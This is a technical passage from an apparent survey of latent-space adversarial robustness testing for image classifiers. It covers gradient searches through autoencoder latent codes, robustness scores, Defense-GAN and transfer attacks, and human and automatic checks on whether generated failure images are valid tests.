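Here s_j(v) is the classifier's score for class j on the image D_y(z₁ + v), and z₁ is the code after the shrinkage that their noise model requires. If the right class scores 7 and the others 5 and 1, the margin is 2. A negative margin means that the classifier is wrong, so the search can stop. Each step is

$$v \leftarrow \Pi_\rho\!\left(v - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla O(v)}{\|\nabla O(v)\|_s}\right)$$

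where ‖·‖ₛ is the L2 norm divided by √n, as before, and Π_ρ is the projection into the ball of radius ρ. Dividing by the gradient's norm gives every step the same length α before projection. Without this, the search would hardly move where the gradient is tiny and would jump wildly where it is huge.

To check a fixed radius, the search starts from a random point in the ball and continues until the classifier errs or the search reaches its step limit. The steps are large enough to reach the edge of the ball from any point inside it.

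The search for the smallest perturbation uses a different schedule. The first run starts at v = 0 with small steps and a large radius ρ of 2.5, where a typical code has norm 1. The norm of the first failure it reaches is the first estimate. Each restart begins from another point, with ρ lowered to the smallest norm at which a failure has been found and the step size lowered in proportion. For example, the first run might find a failure at 0.14, and a second run, with ρ set to 0.14, might find one at 0.11. If later runs find no failure within 0.11, the result is 0.11.

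Buzhinsky and colleagues generally used 12 restarts. For the smallest perturbations on CelebA and LSUN, they used a single run with smaller steps, after checking that this did not significantly change the scores. They also tried DeepFool, an algorithm that chooses its step sizes to reach the classifier's boundary quickly, but it often diverged in latent space. Limiting the size of the gradients fixed this, but DeepFool then often needed more than a few steps and had no clear advantage over PGD.

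PGD can get stuck at a point where the classifier is still right and every small move raises the margin. Large generators such as diffusion models add another problem, because an exact gradient has to pass back through the long series of denoising steps that produces the image. *SCOOTER* (2025) describes an attack that searches a diffusion model's latent space with an approximate gradient. If such a search finds no failure, the approximation may be the reason.

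### The scores built on the search

Local latent adversarial robustness (LLAR) describes how close a single code is to a failure. Buzhinsky and colleagues define it as the likelihood, under their noise model, of the most likely perturbation that makes the classifier err, so a low value means a robust classifier. The formula in their preprint asks for the largest likelihood threshold above which every perturbation is harmless. It should ask for the smallest, because any higher threshold also qualifies. They then convert the likelihood into a norm, which is easier to use:

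$$R(z,y) = \min\left\{\|v\|_s \;:\; f\!\left(D_y\!\left(\tfrac{z}{\sqrt{1+e^2}}+v\right)\right)\neq y\right\}$$

In this form, a larger R means greater robustness. Two of the four scores for the whole classifier are averages of R, like adversarial severity, and the other two are the share of codes for which R exceeds a fixed radius ρ.

| Score | Starting codes | Needs an encoder | What it reports |
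|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial reconstruction severity (LARS) | Real test images | Yes | Average of R |
| Latent adversarial generation severity (LAGS) | Random draws from the prior | No | Average of R |
| Latent adversarial reconstruction accuracy (LARA) | Real test images | Yes | Share with R > ρ |
| Latent adversarial generation accuracy (LAGA) | Random draws from the prior | No | Share with R > ρ |

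If three test images have R values of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.20, LARS is about 0.123 and LARA at ρ = 0.1 is 2/3. LLAR needs an encoder only when the starting point is a photograph.

LARA and LAGA take less computation to estimate, because the search can stop at the first failure within ρ instead of looking for the nearest one. But the tester has to choose ρ, which Buzhinsky and colleagues set to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on CelebA and LSUN. Like latent generation accuracy, LAGS and LAGA aren't limited by the number of test images, but generated images may look worse than reconstructions.

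### Latent searches with a pixel limit

Some searches move through latent space but limit the change in pixels, so the limit means the same thing whichever autoencoder is used. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) used such a search in *The Robust Manifold Defense* to break Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with a similar image from a GAN before classifying it. Ordinary gradient attacks struggle with Defense-GAN because it finds the similar image through an optimisation that gradients don't readily pass through.

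Their general method doesn't start from a given image. It looks for two codes whose images are close together but get very different answers:

$$\max_{z,z'}\ L\big(f(G(z)),\,f(G(z'))\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta+\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the attacker's pixel limit and η is the largest distance the defence accepts between an input and its replacement. By the triangle inequality, if an attacked image is within ε of the original, and each is within η of its replacement, the two replacements are within 2η + ε of each other. So if no two codes that generate images this close get different answers, no attack of size ε can change the defended classifier's answer. Finding a pair that gets different answers doesn't show that such an attack exists, because the two images may not be close to any real one.

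To attack a particular digit x, Jalal and colleagues search for a single code and keep its image near x with a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

$$\max_{z}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ L(z) + \lambda\,\big(b - \|G(z)-x\|\big)$$

where b is the pixel limit and L(z) measures how wrong the classifier is. If the image is too far from x, the bracket is negative, so λ rises and the search puts more weight on returning to the allowed range. They start from the code whose image is nearest to x and keep the best of several runs. They also average the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, because Defense-GAN may choose a slightly different replacement each time.

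Defense-GAN's developers had claimed 96% accuracy under attack. An earlier attack, which approximated the missing gradient, reduced this to 55%, and Jalal and colleagues reduced it to 3%. Both attacks used the same pixel limit and the same settings for the defence, so the drop from 55% to 3% came from a better search. Taken as written, their formula for the limit is fairly generous, since it allows an L2 change of about 4.0, or a typical pixel change of 14% of the brightness range. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also describes Defense-GAN as broken by this search.

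A Lagrange multiplier pushes the search towards the limit but does not guarantee that the final image stays within it. When Jalal and colleagues searched for pairs of CelebA faces, they aimed for an average squared difference of 0.0002 per colour value but accepted pairs up to 0.0005. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the pairs met this looser limit, and the classifier gave different answers for the two faces in 57% of those.

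Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, use an even softer limit with a much larger autoencoder, that of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their aim is transfer, which means making an image that fools one classifier, the surrogate, and then using it against others that the search never queried. Starting from an image's code, they take 150 gradient steps to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(D(z))),y)\big] + 10\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\ |D(z)_i-x_i|-\epsilon\big)$$

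where m is the number of pixel values and t is a random resizing and cropping, with four draws per step. These transformations keep the search from relying on one particular way of preparing the image. The second term penalises pixel changes above ε = 16/255. Every ten steps, the method also blurs the latent perturbation slightly to suppress artefacts. The latent perturbation itself has no radius.

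Shaar and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet-type images with a single random seed. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled nine classifiers 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best competing method, the pixel-space attack P2FA. Both averages include ResNet-50, which both methods fooled every time. Without it, they are 88.7% and 81.3%. The advantage comes entirely from the four transformer-based classifiers. P2FA did better on all four other convolutional networks, although by only 0.2 points on one.

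Encoding and decoding alone, without any search, had an average success rate of 10.2%, so up to about a ninth of the full method's successes may not have needed a latent perturbation. The table gives this baseline along with several versions of the attack.

| Version, with ResNet-50 as surrogate | Average success | Average PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 10.2% | 25.98 |
| Latent search alone | 96.8% | 19.87 |
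| Latent search with pixel penalty | 96.5% | 20.24 |
| Latent search with penalty and random transformations | 98.2% | 19.76 |
| Full method, including blurring | 89.9% | 22.26 |

Shaar and colleagues limit the change to each pixel to 16/255. They do not report how many images exceed this limit, but some must, because any image within it has a PSNR of at least 24.05 dB and the full method averages only 22.26 dB. That average corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 20/255. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, average success is 98.4%, but the PSNR is 18.75 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 29/255. P2FA averages 26.92 dB with ResNet-50, so the two methods were not compared under equal pixel limits.

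The penalty is too weak to enforce the limit. If every pixel exceeded the limit by 10/255, the penalty would be about 0.4. Lowering the correct class's probability from 1% to 0.1% improves the first term by 2.3, which far outweighs that penalty. As a result, raising the limit ε from 4/255 to 32/255 barely changed the success rate, which stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9%.

Shaar and colleagues chose a soft penalty because clipping the pixels and encoding the image again would not preserve the code. A tester could keep the soft penalty during the search and count only failures whose final image is within the limit. Part of the excess over the limit probably comes from reconstruction error, since the penalty measures the change from the original photograph, not from its reconstruction.

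### When the search misses failures

As in pixel tests, an incomplete search can make R too large but never too small, provided the decoded images are fair tests. Averaging over many images doesn't remove this error, so LARS, LAGS, LARA and LAGA are all too high.

The ranking of classifiers can be wrong if the search overestimates the distance to the nearest failure more for some classifiers than for others. Suppose the nearest failures are at 0.10 for classifier A and 0.09 for classifier B. If the search finds failures at 0.11 for A and 0.14 for B, perhaps because B's gradients are less informative, B will look more robust even though A is. Rankings are especially vulnerable to this error when scores are close. On CelebA at e = 0.5, the non-robust and noise-trained networks of Buzhinsky and colleagues had LARS values of 0.0972 and 0.0957. If the search overestimated the first value by 2%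 more than the second, the measured order would be the reverse of the true one. Buzhinsky and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings may be wrong for this reason, and that no experiments had shown PGD to be as reliable in latent space as in pixel space.

The simplest check is to add restarts and steps until the scores stop falling. This helps when different starting points lead to different failures, but it can't reveal a weakness common to every run. The tester should therefore also use several methods, preferably including one that doesn't use gradients, and keep the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each image. Defense-GAN's accuracy, for example, was 55% under one attack and 3% under another.

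A larger radius can also expose a faulty search. Every failure within a small ball is also in a larger one around the same centre, so the true share of images that survive can't rise with the radius. If the measured share rises, the search is missing failures.

Pixel tests allow a stronger version of this check. With an L-infinity radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier should do better than chance. The same reasoning doesn't apply to latent tests in which each class has its own decoder. If the decoder for the digit 3 produced a recognisable 3 from every code, a perfect classifier would classify its images correctly at any latent radius.

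Even if accuracy never rises as the radius grows, a very small fall is a reason to check whether the search is working. Jalal and colleagues also used their pairs of codes to train a digit classifier. Under PGD, its accuracy was 96.26% with an L2 pixel limit of 1.5 and 95.21% with a limit of 2.5. Accuracy fell much more for the two networks they compared it with, from 89.93% to 76.09% and from 91.88% to 69.59%. The new classifier may really be that robust, but the results would look similar if PGD worked poorly on it. Raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 100 changed its accuracy by at most 0.05 points, but this doesn't rule out a poor search because both tests used the same kind.

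Random sampling is a useful baseline for PGD. If it finds nearer failures than PGD with the same number of decoded images, something is wrong with the gradient search. Beating random sampling is only weak evidence that PGD works well, however, because random samples rarely land near the closest failure in a large latent space.

The tester can also try the search on a problem with a known answer. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) does this for a query-only search that tries to map the whole failing region instead of finding single failures. The search fits a model that predicts which inputs fail, corrects the model with queries set aside for that purpose, and then samples both the edge and the interior of the predicted region. The paper tests it on mathematical functions whose failing region could be calculated exactly and was set to 5% of the space. On two of the functions, with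 100 dimensions and 650 queries, the model recognised only 23% and 20% of the failing points, compared with 9% and 0.2% without the correction step.

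## When a decoded image is not a valid test

An incomplete search makes a classifier look more robust than it is, while invalid test images make it look less robust. If the search finds an invalid image at a latent distance of 0.05, the measured distance to failure is 0.05, even if the nearest valid image that the classifier gets wrong is at 0.12. These two errors may not cancel out, because one depends on the search and the other on the decoder.

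### When the true label changes

In the notation of Stutz and colleagues, an on-manifold adversarial example x̃ for an image x with label y satisfies

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(y\,|\,\tilde x) > p(y'\,|\,\tilde x)\ \ \text{for every } y'\neq y$$

Here p(y|x̃) is the probability that an image looking like x̃ has the label y in the real data. If 90% of such images are 5s and 10% are 6s, the true label is 5 and a classifier that predicts "6" is wrong. If 30% are 5s and 70% are 6s, "6" is the right prediction, and a test that expects "5" wrongly counts it as an error.

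A small latent step doesn't ensure that the second condition holds. A handwritten 5 turns into a 6 when its lower curve closes on the left. Suppose one latent coordinate controls this gap, from 0 for a wide-open 5 to 1 for a closed 6, and that both labels are equally likely at 0.5. A 5 that starts at 0.1 is still a 5 after moving 0.3 towards 1, but one that starts at 0.45 becomes a 6 after moving just over 0.05. A radius small enough to keep the most nearly closed 5 in the test set from becoming a 6 would hardly change the others.

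The search tends to find images whose correct label has changed, which makes them invalid as tests. With two possible labels, a classifier that always gave the more probable one would change its answer exactly where the original label's probability fell to 0.5, so every failure the search reported would be a real change of label. We should therefore expect a larger share of reported failures to be invalid when the classifier is better. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) cites an earlier study by the same researchers, which found that failure-inducing images were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was of high quality.

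The definition also allows very ambiguous images. If 51% of the images that look like x̃ are 5s and 49% are 6s, the answer "6" counts as a failure, even though no classifier could be right about such images much more than half the time. A tester who wants clear failures should require a wider margin.

The same problem arises outside latent space. Stutz and colleagues use their definition to question a well-known theoretical argument that accuracy and robustness conflict. In the toy dataset behind that argument, the adversary may change an example's true label, so some answers counted as errors are correct.

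### What class-specific decoders leave open

Stutz and colleagues rely on their class-specific decoders to keep the label unchanged. Bayes' rule shows why such decoders can't guarantee this:

$$\frac{p(5\,|\,\tilde x)}{p(6\,|\,\tilde x)} = \frac{p(\tilde x\,|\,5)\;p(5)}{p(\tilde x\,|\,6)\;p(6)}$$

A class-specific decoder models only p(x̃|5), the distribution of images among 5s. Suppose 5s and 6s are equally common, and a nearly closed lower curve appears in one 5 in 10,000 but in one 6 in 100. A perfect decoder for 5s should occasionally draw that shape, but an image with that shape is 100 times as likely to be a 6. The decoder can therefore guarantee only that its image could be a 5, whereas the definition requires 5 to be the most probable label.

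If the training data contain a few 6s labelled as 5s, the decoder for 5s learns to generate 6s as well. It may also blend features of different 5s into a shape that nobody would read as a 5.

A tester with one autoencoder per class can check a suspect image with little compute by passing it through all of them. If the autoencoder for 6s reconstructs a suspect 5 as accurately as the one for 5s does, the label is in doubt and a person should look at the image. The check can't settle the label itself, because reconstruction error is only a rough guide to probability.

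### Codes that the decoder handles badly

The definition doesn't help with an image that shows nothing recognisable, because there are no similar real images whose labels could be used to judge it. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their adversarial examples, including a misshapen "A", lie off the true manifold, and that most of their CelebA examples are not very realistic.

Decoded images with artefacts do not necessarily come from improbable codes. In the CelebA results of Buzhinsky and colleagues at e = 0.5, about half of the perturbed images had artefacts, but the perturbed codes were more likely under the prior than the original ones.

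The shrinkage explains this. Even if the average perturbation that fools the non-robust network pointed straight outwards from the shrunk code, it would raise the norm to only 22.4, which is below the 22.6 of a typical original code. If the perturbation is perpendicular to the shrunk code, the new norm is about 20.3, and the Gaussian density there is about 10²¹ times as high as at the original code.

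A decoder can work badly even at a point of high density, and PIONEER's training included no codes that short. But length can't be the whole explanation, because image quality was better at e = 1, where the codes are even shorter. The direction of the perturbation probably matters too, because a search selects directions that change the classifier's prediction, and damaging the image is one way to do that. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that stronger shrinkage moves codes towards an "averaged" member of the class, which may leave fewer weak spots in the decoder for the search to find.

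On MNIST, the search left the region where the generators had been trained. The digits are so easy to classify that only large perturbations changed the classifier's output, and these greatly increased the norm of the codes. The MNIST distances may therefore partly reflect where the generator fails.

Lower image quality can also reduce the distances directly. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that randomly generated images needed smaller perturbations than reconstructions of real ones. They suggest that the generated images' poorer quality makes the classifier less confident to begin with. For the non-robust network at e = 0.5, the average distance for generated images (LAGS) was lower than for reconstructions (LARS) by 30% on CelebA and by 42% on LSUN, where the generated images had visible flaws. On MNIST the difference was about 1%.

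Users of GANs often apply a similar kind of shrinkage, called truncation. It moves a code w towards the average code w̄:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w-\bar w)$$

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the code unchanged, and lower values make the images more typical and less varied. If the average code is zero, the shrinkage used by Buzhinsky and colleagues corresponds to ψ = 0.89 at e = 0.5 and ψ = 0.71 at e = 1.

In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tested how truncation affects the validity of failures. They used StyleGAN2 generators that generate images of a requested class. Their search mixed an image's latent code with that of a rival class and looked for the smallest share of the rival code that changed the classifier's answer. For each setting, people reviewed 25 failures that had passed automatic screening.

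| Dataset | Valid of 25, no truncation | Valid of 25, ψ = 0.6 | Diversity (LPIPS), no truncation | Diversity (LPIPS), ψ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 | 20 | 0.194 | 0.152 |
| Fashion MNIST | 23 | 24 | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 17 | 0.424 | 0.383 |

Diversity here is the average perceptual distance between the valid images. Truncation nearly doubled the number of valid MNIST failures but made the valid images more alike. With 25 images per setting, the CIFAR-10 difference could easily be due to chance. Truncation also tests the classifier on more typical images, so a tester interested in unusual inputs should use it sparingly.

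### Gaps between groups of images

If real images fall into separate groups, some bad images are unavoidable, however well the decoder is trained. A Gaussian prior covers the whole latent space without a break, and neural decoders are continuous, which means that a small enough change to the code makes only a small change to the image. A continuous function can't turn an unbroken space into separate pieces, so the decoder must also produce images that connect the groups.

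Suppose an image is a single pixel that in real data is always black (0) or white (1), and its code is a single number. If the decoder returns black at z = −1 and white at z = 1, it must return every shade of grey at codes in between. Training can squeeze the grey codes into a narrow interval, say from −0.005 to 0.005. Only about 0.4% of random codes fall there, so a tester who looks at random samples would probably think the decoder is excellent.

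An adversarial search, by contrast, will almost certainly end in that interval, because the classifier's output has to change somewhere between black and white. The nearest apparent failure to any black image is therefore grey. The same problem arises when a single decoder generates both cats and trucks, since the images between the two classes may show neither.

Using a separate decoder for each class removes the connections between classes, but not those between groups within a class. For example, male faces with glasses and those without may form separate groups. If so, the decoder for male faces must produce some images with half-faded frames. The label "male" is still correct for these images, but they don't look like real photographs.

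A decoder that crosses a gap over a short latent distance has to change the image quickly. In the one-pixel example, the pixel value rises from 0 to 1 over a latent distance of 0.01, a slope of 100. A tester can therefore measure how fast the image changes around each reported failure and flag the codes where the rate is unusually high. Riccio and Tonella attribute the invalid images from generative models to a "lack of continuity in the latent space". The decoders are mathematically continuous, but such abrupt transitions would look much like discontinuities.

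### What people see in reported failures

Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people on a crowdsourcing platform to label images that had fooled a classifier. They compared five test generators, programs that produce such images automatically. Each generator supplied 100 images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and, with one exception, 20 for ImageNet. Two people saw each image, and each either chose a class or answered that it showed nothing of the right kind. An image counted as valid if both people gave it a class. Riccio and Tonella left images out of the analysis if the two people disagreed about validity.

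The table shows DLFuzz, which adds slight pixel noise, and the two generators that use a generative model. Sinvad adds random noise to one latent coordinate at a time, while Feature Perturbations changes the output of the generative model's first layers. "Label kept" is the percentage of valid images that people assigned to the original class.

| Generator | MNIST valid | MNIST label kept | SVHN valid | SVHN label kept | ImageNet valid | ImageNet label kept |
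|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |

Of the 100 SVHN images that Sinvad reported as failures, the two assessors agreed on 74 and judged 67 of those valid, but only about 6 of the 67 still showed the original digit. So about 6 of the 100 were confirmed classifier errors. Most of the others looked like proper house numbers but showed a different digit.

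Riccio and Tonella think Sinvad did worse than Feature Perturbations because Sinvad doesn't keep values inside the generative model within the range seen in training. Their study used only one class per dataset, the digit 5 for both digit datasets and pizza for ImageNet. A 5 may change into another digit more easily than most digits do.

People assigned half of the valid images that DLFuzz generated from SVHN to a different class, even though slight pixel noise shouldn't turn one digit into another. Some of the original photographs were probably hard to read, since SVHN images are small and often include parts of neighbouring digits. A human study should therefore include unaltered reconstructions. If people relabel 20% of those, a similar share of the relabelled failures may have nothing to do with the latent perturbation.

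*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models on a larger scale, with 364 assessors. All three used the same evolutionary search, which started from 100 images or codes per model, excluding any that the classifier got wrong. The GANs received the class as an input and the diffusion models received it in a text prompt, but the VAEs received no class information. Two people again judged each image, and the table below does not count an image as valid if they disagreed. The results are for the larger of two starting step sizes.

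| Task | Model | Reported failures | Valid | Valid and label kept | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 73 | 36 | 36% |
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 26 | 8 | 12% |
| SVHN | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 12 | 4 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
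| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 | 27% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizza | VAE | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60% |
| ImageNet, pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

Together, these rows contain 1,104 reported failures. People judged 687 of the images valid, and 363 of those kept their label, which is a third of all the reported failures. Even a class-specific generator does not guarantee the right label. In the MNIST results for the GAN, 25 of the 67 valid images no longer showed the requested digit.

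Reducing the starting step to a tenth of its size raised the share of images that were valid and kept their label only from 33% to 38%. This comparison is weak evidence about small latent distances, because the search doubles its step whenever it makes no progress and limits each coordinate only to the range seen in training. A test with a strict latent radius might produce fewer label changes.

The diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, produced the most valid, label-preserving failures on CIFAR-10 and both ImageNet tasks but the fewest on the two digit datasets. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it had trouble adapting from colour pictures to greyscale digits. A more powerful generator evidently does not guarantee valid tests outside the kind of image it handles well.

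Newer methods try to keep the image realistic during the search. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) attach a small trainable network to a frozen diffusion model and adjust it afresh for each test image until the classifier errs. They report that people rated the results up to 90% more realistic than those of earlier generators, which often left visible artefacts. That figure is a best-case relative improvement, so it doesn't show what share of the reported failures is valid.

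### Automatic filters

Human review is slow, so several methods try to remove invalid images automatically. Riccio and Tonella tested two filters based on VAEs. Both assume that a VAE reconstructs images like its training data well and other images badly, and both reject an image if the reconstruction is too poor. They differ mainly in how they set the threshold:

- DAIV, by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, needs a second dataset of images that are certainly invalid, such as clothing for a digit classifier. It picks the threshold that best separates this dataset from the normal one.
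- SelfOracle needs only normal images. It fits a curve to their reconstruction errors and sets the threshold so that it would reject a chosen share of them, in this study 0.01%.

The filters agreed with people on 78% of images overall, but they did badly on images from generative models. People judged 26 images from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations invalid, and neither filter rejected any of them. SelfOracle accepted all the images from these generators. DAIV rejected 11 of the 343 valid ones, so using it would have made the test set slightly worse. A stricter threshold might have rejected some of the invalid images, but also more of the valid ones.

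A VAE filter tends to accept a latent generator's images because the filter and generator learn from the same kind of data. On ImageNet, both VAEs had learned such a wide range of small visual features that they could reconstruct incoherent patchworks of them. On MNIST, however, DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz images that people accepted, because faint noise had altered the plain black background. Even a VAE filter without these faults would miss label changes, since a digit that has been changed into a clean 6 still looks normal.

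A failure that closely resembles its starting image isn't necessarily a valid test, because a close copy of a malformed image will also be malformed. Merabishvili and colleagues screened failures by requiring the classifier to be confident about the starting image and the structural similarity (SSIM) between the two images to meet a threshold of 0.95. Without truncation, people still rejected 14 of the 25 MNIST failures that passed.

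A GAN's own discriminator may be a poor filter for invalid images because the generator was trained against it, so the faults that remain are likely to be ones it misses. A separately trained discriminator avoids this problem but may reject valid images for faint traces of the generator that no person would notice. It also can't detect a label change unless it is given the class as input.

Foundation model-oriented robustness, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, uses a large pretrained model as the judge. This model can check both the label and the quality of an image, but it may make the same mistakes as the classifier under test, especially if both learned from similar data. If both classify an unusual 5 as a 6, the test discards a real failure as a label change, and the classifier looks more robust than it is. A search that uses the judge as a constraint can also make the classifier look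 less robust than it is, because the search may find images for which the judge accepts a wrong label.

A tester can correct for a filter's errors by first measuring them on a sample that people have labelled. Suppose the filter accepts a share a of valid failures and a share b of invalid ones. If it accepts K of N reported failures, the estimated number of valid ones is

$$V = \frac{K-bN}{a-b}$$

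Suppose a validator accepts a share a = 0.9 of valid images and b = 0.2 of invalid ones. If it accepts 48 of 100 failures, the estimated number of valid failures is V = (48 − 20)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 40. This estimate holds only if the labelled sample used to measure a and b comes from the same generator and search as the failures. It is also unreliable when a and b are close. SelfOracle accepted all the images from generative models, valid or not, so a and b are both 1, the formula gives 0/0, and the number of valid failures can't be estimated from SelfOracle's verdicts.

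### An audit of 100 reported failures

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester runs a latent search on 400 photographs and finds a failure for 100 of them, a failure rate of 25%. The tester then checks the failures in three steps.

| Step | Failures removed | Failures left | Images in the score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | | 100 | 400 | 25.0% |
| Remove images already misclassified as plain reconstructions | 12 | 88 | 388 | 22.7% |
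| Remove images to which people give another label | 31 | 57 | 388 | 14.7% |
| Remove images that people judge unrealistic | 17 | 40 | 388 | 10.3% |

The score excludes the 12 images that fail as plain reconstructions. For the next two steps, people should see the images without the classifier's answers, so that the answers don't influence them.

The 48 images removed in those two steps stay in the denominator, but the tester can't yet count them as passed, because the search stopped at an invalid failure for each one and there may be a valid failure elsewhere within the radius. The share of images with a valid failure is therefore at least 10.3%. It would be 22.7% if all 48 have one, and higher still if the search also missed failures among the images that passed.

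Skipping the human review can change which of two classifiers looks more robust. Suppose a second classifier fails on 70 of the same 388 images, and people confirm 55 of those failures. Before the review, it looks more robust than the first, with a failure rate of 18.0% compared with 22.7%. If only confirmed failures count, it looks less robust, with a rate of 14.2% compared with 10.3%.

The tester can narrow the range for the first classifier by searching again from the 48 unresolved images, skipping any failure that people have rejected or would reject. If this search finds valid failures for 11 of them, the confirmed total rises to 51 and the failure rate to 13.1%. The other 37 then count as passed, although the search may have missed a valid failure.

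## What latent-space tests find that pixel tests do not

Latent tests need an autoencoder and much more computation than pixel tests, so they are worth running only if they reveal something that pixel tests miss. Several research groups have measured both kinds of robustness on the same classifiers. They agree that training against one kind of attack gives little protection against the other, but they disagree about whether latent robustness measures anything beyond a classifier's accuracy.

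### Varying the amount of training data

Stutz and colleagues kept the design of their classifiers fixed and changed the test error by varying the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. They trained five networks for each training set size and averaged the results. They used FONTS, their dataset of synthetic letters with a known manifold, as well as EMNIST (handwriting), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA, whose manifolds they had to learn with VAE-GANs.

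The pixel attack used 1,000 test images and the latent attack used 2,500, with a limit of 0.3 in each space. The score is the success rate, the share of correctly classified images for which the attack finds an error. Images that a network already misclassifies don't count, so higher accuracy doesn't automatically improve its score.

The latent success rate fell as the test error fell. The relation was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where Stutz and colleagues think their decoders' images were too unlike real test errors. It also appeared on CelebA, even though most of the latent examples there weren't realistic. But the pixel success rate hardly changed with the test error unless the network had trained on pixel attacks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that "on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization" and that pixel robustness is mostly independent of it.

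A pixel success rate that stays flat as test error changes is weak evidence that pixel robustness and test error are unrelated if the attack nearly always succeeds. With multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks without convolutions, the pixel success rate stayed near 100% whatever the test error. One network could need twice as large a change as another, and both would still fail within the limit on the size of the change. Two other results don't have this problem. On CelebA, the average size of the pixel change led to the same conclusion as the success rate. Transfer attacks, which reuse changes made against another network, succeeded far less often, and on FONTS and EMNIST their success rate still didn't follow the test error.

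Stutz and colleagues also suggest why pixel attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles. Suppose a well-trained classifier has the same low loss on every realistic image near x. Moving along the manifold then leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to the manifold, and PGD follows it. More training images would improve the classifier on the manifold but would include nothing off the manifold, which fits the flat pixel curves. The assumption of constant loss can't hold everywhere, because the loss has to rise near any on-manifold failure.

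*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports a compatible result for CIFAR-10. Some of its PGD searches could move only along a local approximation of the manifold, and others only away from it. The searches away from the manifold found errors much closer to the test image than those found along it, and only slightly farther than those found by an unrestricted search.

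### Varying the training method

The table gives the results from Buzhinsky and colleagues' preprint for the five kinds of network described earlier, which differ in how they were trained. Severity is the average pixel distance to the nearest error, in scaled L2 norm, and LARS is the average latent distance, starting from real images at noise level e = 0.5.

| Network | CelebA clean | Severity | LARS | LSUN clean | Severity | LARS | MNIST clean | Severity | LARS |
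|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.0801 | 94.3% | 0.0025 | 0.0794 | 98.2% | 0.0919 | 0.3061 |
| Non-robust | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0972 | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.1062 | 99.2% | 0.0892 | 0.3300 |
| Augmented | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0914 | 97.5% | 0.0051 | 0.1037 | 98.7% | 0.1124 | 0.3373 |
| Robust | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0957 | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.0976 | 99.1% | 0.1702 | 0.3316 |
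| Both | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.0828 | 95.0% | 0.0192 | 0.1017 | 98.3% | 0.1687 | 0.3385 |

The noise-trained "robust" network scores much better than the non-robust one in pixel space, but not in latent space. Its pixel severity is 3.5 times as high on CelebA, 5.4 times as high on LSUN and 1.9 times as high on MNIST. Its LARS is 2% lower on CelebA, 8% lower on LSUN and practically the same on MNIST.

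On both CelebA and LSUN, LARS ranks the five networks in the same order as clean accuracy, except that the last two are swapped. On a single dataset, two unrelated rankings of five networks would agree this closely about 4% of the time. The two results aren't independent evidence, however, because both datasets use the same five training methods, and the undertrained network does badly on both.

Part of the agreement arises because LARS includes a zero for each reconstruction that the network already misclassifies. Dividing LARS by the accuracy on reconstructions (LRA) roughly removes the effect of these zeros. On CelebA, the non-robust and noise-trained networks then both score 0.099. On LSUN, the four fully trained networks score between 0.106 and 0.110, and only the undertrained one is clearly lower, at 0.085.

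The noise-trained networks were often less accurate, which may hide a benefit of the training. On LSUN, the noise-trained network has a 23% higher LARS than the undertrained one at similar clean accuracy (93.5% and 94.3%), so noise training may improve latent robustness on that dataset. The closest comparison on CelebA is between the undertrained network and the one trained with both augmentation and noise, and their LARS values differ by only 3%.

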